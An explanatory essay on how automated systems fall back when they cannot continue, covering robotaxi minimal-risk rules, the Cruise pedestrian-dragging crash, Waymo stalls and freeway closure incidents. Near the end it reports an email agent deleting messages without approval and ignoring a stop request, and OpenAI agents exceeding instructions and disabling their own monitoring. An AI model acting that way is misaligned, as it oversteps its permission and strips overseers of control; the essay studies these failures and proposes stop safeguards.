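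It is also often unclear whether a deployed fallback was learned. A robotaxi combines trained networks with hand-written rules, and public documents rarely identify which of them made the car stop or pull over. The cases below are therefore evidence about whole systems, including remote staff, and only indirect evidence about trained policies.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car can't continue its trip, it is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a car can meet the definition without being in the least risky state available.

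California's earlier definition of "minimal risk condition" applied when the driving system failed or a human driver didn't respond to a request to take over. The California DMV's January 2026 draft of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) extends it to any trip that "cannot or should not be continued". A car with no faults may therefore need to reach the minimal risk condition because a constraint blocks its route.

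The European rules require the car to stop in this way after a crash, after a failure that prevents it from driving, and when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as when heavy snow begins. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and stop in the safest place that the traffic and road allow. It may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, stopping at that braking rate takes 112.5 metres. A car that first has to cross two lanes to the hard shoulder needs much more distance, so the braking condition from the earlier proofs has to include the route to a safe stopping place.

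The rules also require the car to record each time it starts the manoeuvre, reaches the stopped state or asks a remote operator for help, along with the reason. Someone with access to these records could count successful fallbacks, but the records aren't necessarily public.

Regulators have also begun to address needless fallbacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The rules allow such a car to continue if it only appears to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error.

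A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under one of the two UN agreements involved, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations notice, 2026). The United States belongs to the other agreement, under which each country starts its own process for bringing the rules into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

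In *ADS* (2026), a note from April, the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft wouldn't require companies to report a stop in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other road users during the manoeuvre, as long as the car came to a stop. A company could then report that every fallback had succeeded even if one of its cars had stopped on a railway crossing.

### A pullover with a person under the car

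On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman used two investigations to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
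| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers the wheel slip as a fault and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for 30 metres.

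After the impact, the robotaxi had to stay still while someone might be under it. It met this constraint when it stopped, but it started moving again a twentieth of a second later. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It chose to pull over because it had misclassified the impact as a side collision.

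This was a missed danger, one of the three ways caution can fail in new conditions. The car could have stayed still, and that would have worked. Its sensors had also picked up much of the information it needed to recognize the danger. Its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. Before the impact, the car had braked for an unidentified object, treating it as a possible pedestrian, but it then drove off as if that were no longer possible.

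The threshold for giving up explains why waiting would have been better even if the software was fairly confident that nobody was under the car. Suppose dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is under it is below 1 in 100,000. No system could reasonably be that sure after hitting an unidentified object. Remote staff connected within five seconds, so a short wait would have given them time to look.

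Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Cruise was already under pressure, having agreed two months earlier to halve its fleet after its cars froze at intersections and obstructed emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine.

The European rules might not have prevented the dragging. After a crash, they require the car to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and they forbid it to resume normal operation until its own checks or an operator confirm that this is safe. But pulling over is arguably part of that manoeuvre. The car's checks might also have passed, because they could have relied on the same mistaken reading of the collision.

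Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this case.

Even for a crash this serious, the record was unreliable at first. According to NHTSA, two of Cruise's reports to the regulator left out the dragging. Koopman's reconstruction relies on two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one of them heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible. Cruise's recall report describes the pedestrian as on the ground before the robotaxi reached her, but Koopman finds that she was at least partly on its bonnet before it ran over her. If Koopman is right, the software could misread a wider range of collisions than the recall report implies.

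### Cars that waited for an answer

Two years after Cruise's car moved when it should have waited, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made the opposite mistake in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped before intersections with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

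Waymo's cars were constrained to enter an intersection only when it was safe and they had the right of way. They seem to have recognised that the traffic lights were out. Waymo designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, so they normally had a permitted way across. Sometimes, however, a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also sent a sudden surge of these requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

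The 7,000 crossings are an unusually good record of success, but calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the cars that got stuck. Seventy stuck cars would be about 1% of attempts, and 700 would be about 9%.

A fallback that works for one car, such as asking remote staff for help, can fail when many cars need it at once. Suppose 20 staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If cars normally send 10 requests a minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Tests that send one car at a time through an intersection where the traffic lights are out would not reveal this delay.

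The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so a car could lose contact with remote staff when it needed them. Axios warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. Stanford CIS adds that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking one another. Staff might then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem.

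Waymo responded by updating its software to handle power cuts better, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports. If the update lets cars cross with fewer confirmations, it should shorten the queue, but a person would be less likely to check the decision when a car misjudges an intersection.

### Cars that drove into closed lanes

Stopping in a traffic lane is much more dangerous on a freeway, so the best fallback there is often to change lanes early or take an exit. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's DMV barred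 Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes, which they were supposed to stay out of because people might be working there. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which gives two possible reasons. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It is therefore unclear whether they recognised the zone.

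A car may enter a coned-off lane because it doesn't recognise the closure, in which case it needs better perception, or because it recognises the closure but gives priority to another constraint. For example, if its planner assigns a penalty of 5 to entering the lane and 8 to squeezing into fast traffic, it will enter the lane. Raising the first penalty to 10 would reverse that choice, but it might also make the car merge dangerously. It would be better to detect the closure sooner, while there is still room for an easy merge.

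Whichever reason applied, the cars don't seem to have fallen back. According to the filing, they were liable to drive through construction zones at speed. A passenger on one of the May trips told CBS News that the car accelerated despite the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in July, but the same kind of incident occurred in November. The cause may have been different that time, but the update didn't cover every closure the cars would meet. This resembles the simulated agents that avoided lava in their training levels and walked into it in new ones.

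On Interstate 280, the car had its turn signal on at one point, so it may have been treating the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed back. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction closure, though any workers in the lane would have been in danger. The main consequence was that Waymo suspended its freeway service, both there and in other states.

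The DMV's order is an external fallback that works even if no car recognises a closure. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit. It can now withdraw permission to drive in the conditions a company handles badly and leave the rest of the permit in place. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

### What the injury figures leave out

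Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These figures are relevant to whether the cars are safer overall, but they provide very little evidence of how well the cars fall back.

None of the three cases would have changed the 82% figure much. The Cruise car would have added one injury crash to Cruise's total whether it stayed still or dragged the pedestrian, because it had already hit her. Only a measure of severity would show the difference. A Waymo car stuck at a dark intersection doesn't add to the total unless someone is hurt in a crash involving it, and neither does a car that drives through a construction zone and happens to miss everyone.

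Some poor fallbacks cause crashes. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and other vehicles ran into them. But an injury total includes injuries from all crashes, so a company could lower its total by driving better in ordinary traffic while its fallbacks got worse.

Rare faults are also hard to detect from mileage. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Over that distance, a fault with the range of rates Cruise estimated for its own would have caused between 0.6 and six dangerous collisions on average. At the lowest rate, there is a 54% chance that it would have caused none.

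Averages per mile also don't show whether failures happened at the same time. If 500 cars got stuck in the same hour, they could block a city, but the rate per mile would be the same as if one car got stuck on each of 500 nights, which would only be a nuisance. The total can also rise while the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although the crash rate per mile has been falling. In California's new reports, companies must state whether several of their cars were stuck at once, which should help to identify failures like the one during the power cut.

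### An email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, described on the social network X how an agent had deleted emails without permission. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to wait for approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. On Yue's much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and continued after Yue messaged it from a phone to stop. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to end the program.

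According to Yue, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long task approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit something important. If the summary left out the instruction to wait, the model's record contained the goal of clearing the inbox but no constraint on how to do it.

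The agent kept deleting because it had lost the constraint, not because the goal outweighed it. Even a model that followed every instruction in its context would have done the same, so training an agent to give constraints more weight wouldn't help, and neither would a larger penalty for violations. The violation rates from dead-end tasks are a poor guide to this failure because they mainly measure what agents do with a constraint they have recently read. The small inbox was similarly misleading as a test, since only the real inbox was large enough to trigger the summary.

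Cruise's robotaxi also lost information it had earlier. Its software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, then lost track of her around the time of the impact and carried on as though she were no longer nearby. A car can often detect a person or a traffic cone again in the next camera image, but nothing in an inbox would show an agent that its user wanted to approve each deletion, so the software has to be designed to preserve that instruction.

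Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, including some in which agents went beyond their instructions. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI said two further cases might be due to harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation for them.

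Those two agents apparently took routine instructions as permission to do more than OpenAI intended. Unlike in Yue's case, the instructions were still available, so preserving them better wouldn't have helped. As with the robotaxi complaints, the number of published cases doesn't show how often this happens.

### Stopping a car and stopping a program

A robotaxi has a defined stopped state and staff who can help it leave it. European rules also require that passengers be able to stop the car, and a 2024 California law requires that a remote operator be able to immobilise it. Software agents often have none of these safeguards. Yue's order to stop reached the agent as another message in the same channel as the task, and the only control that worked was on a computer in another room.

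A safe stop for software depends on the task. An agent sorting email can safely stop after any message, unlike one halfway through a bank transfer. Designers could specify the safe state before the agent starts, as engineers do for cars, and have a separate program bring the agent to that state and then withdraw its access. An email service could also refuse to delete anything until the user approves the deletion. This shield would still work if the agent's software lost the instruction.

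For many office tasks, a safe stop would be easier to provide than it is on a road. A car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard within seconds, whereas a software agent sorting an inbox can usually leave the work unfinished until the user gets back. Agents that ask for help would still run into the difficulty Waymo had during the power cut, because a person who supervises fifty agents can't give fifty careful answers at once. But an agent that can wait safely doesn't need an immediate answer, so the person has less reason to approve requests without reading them.
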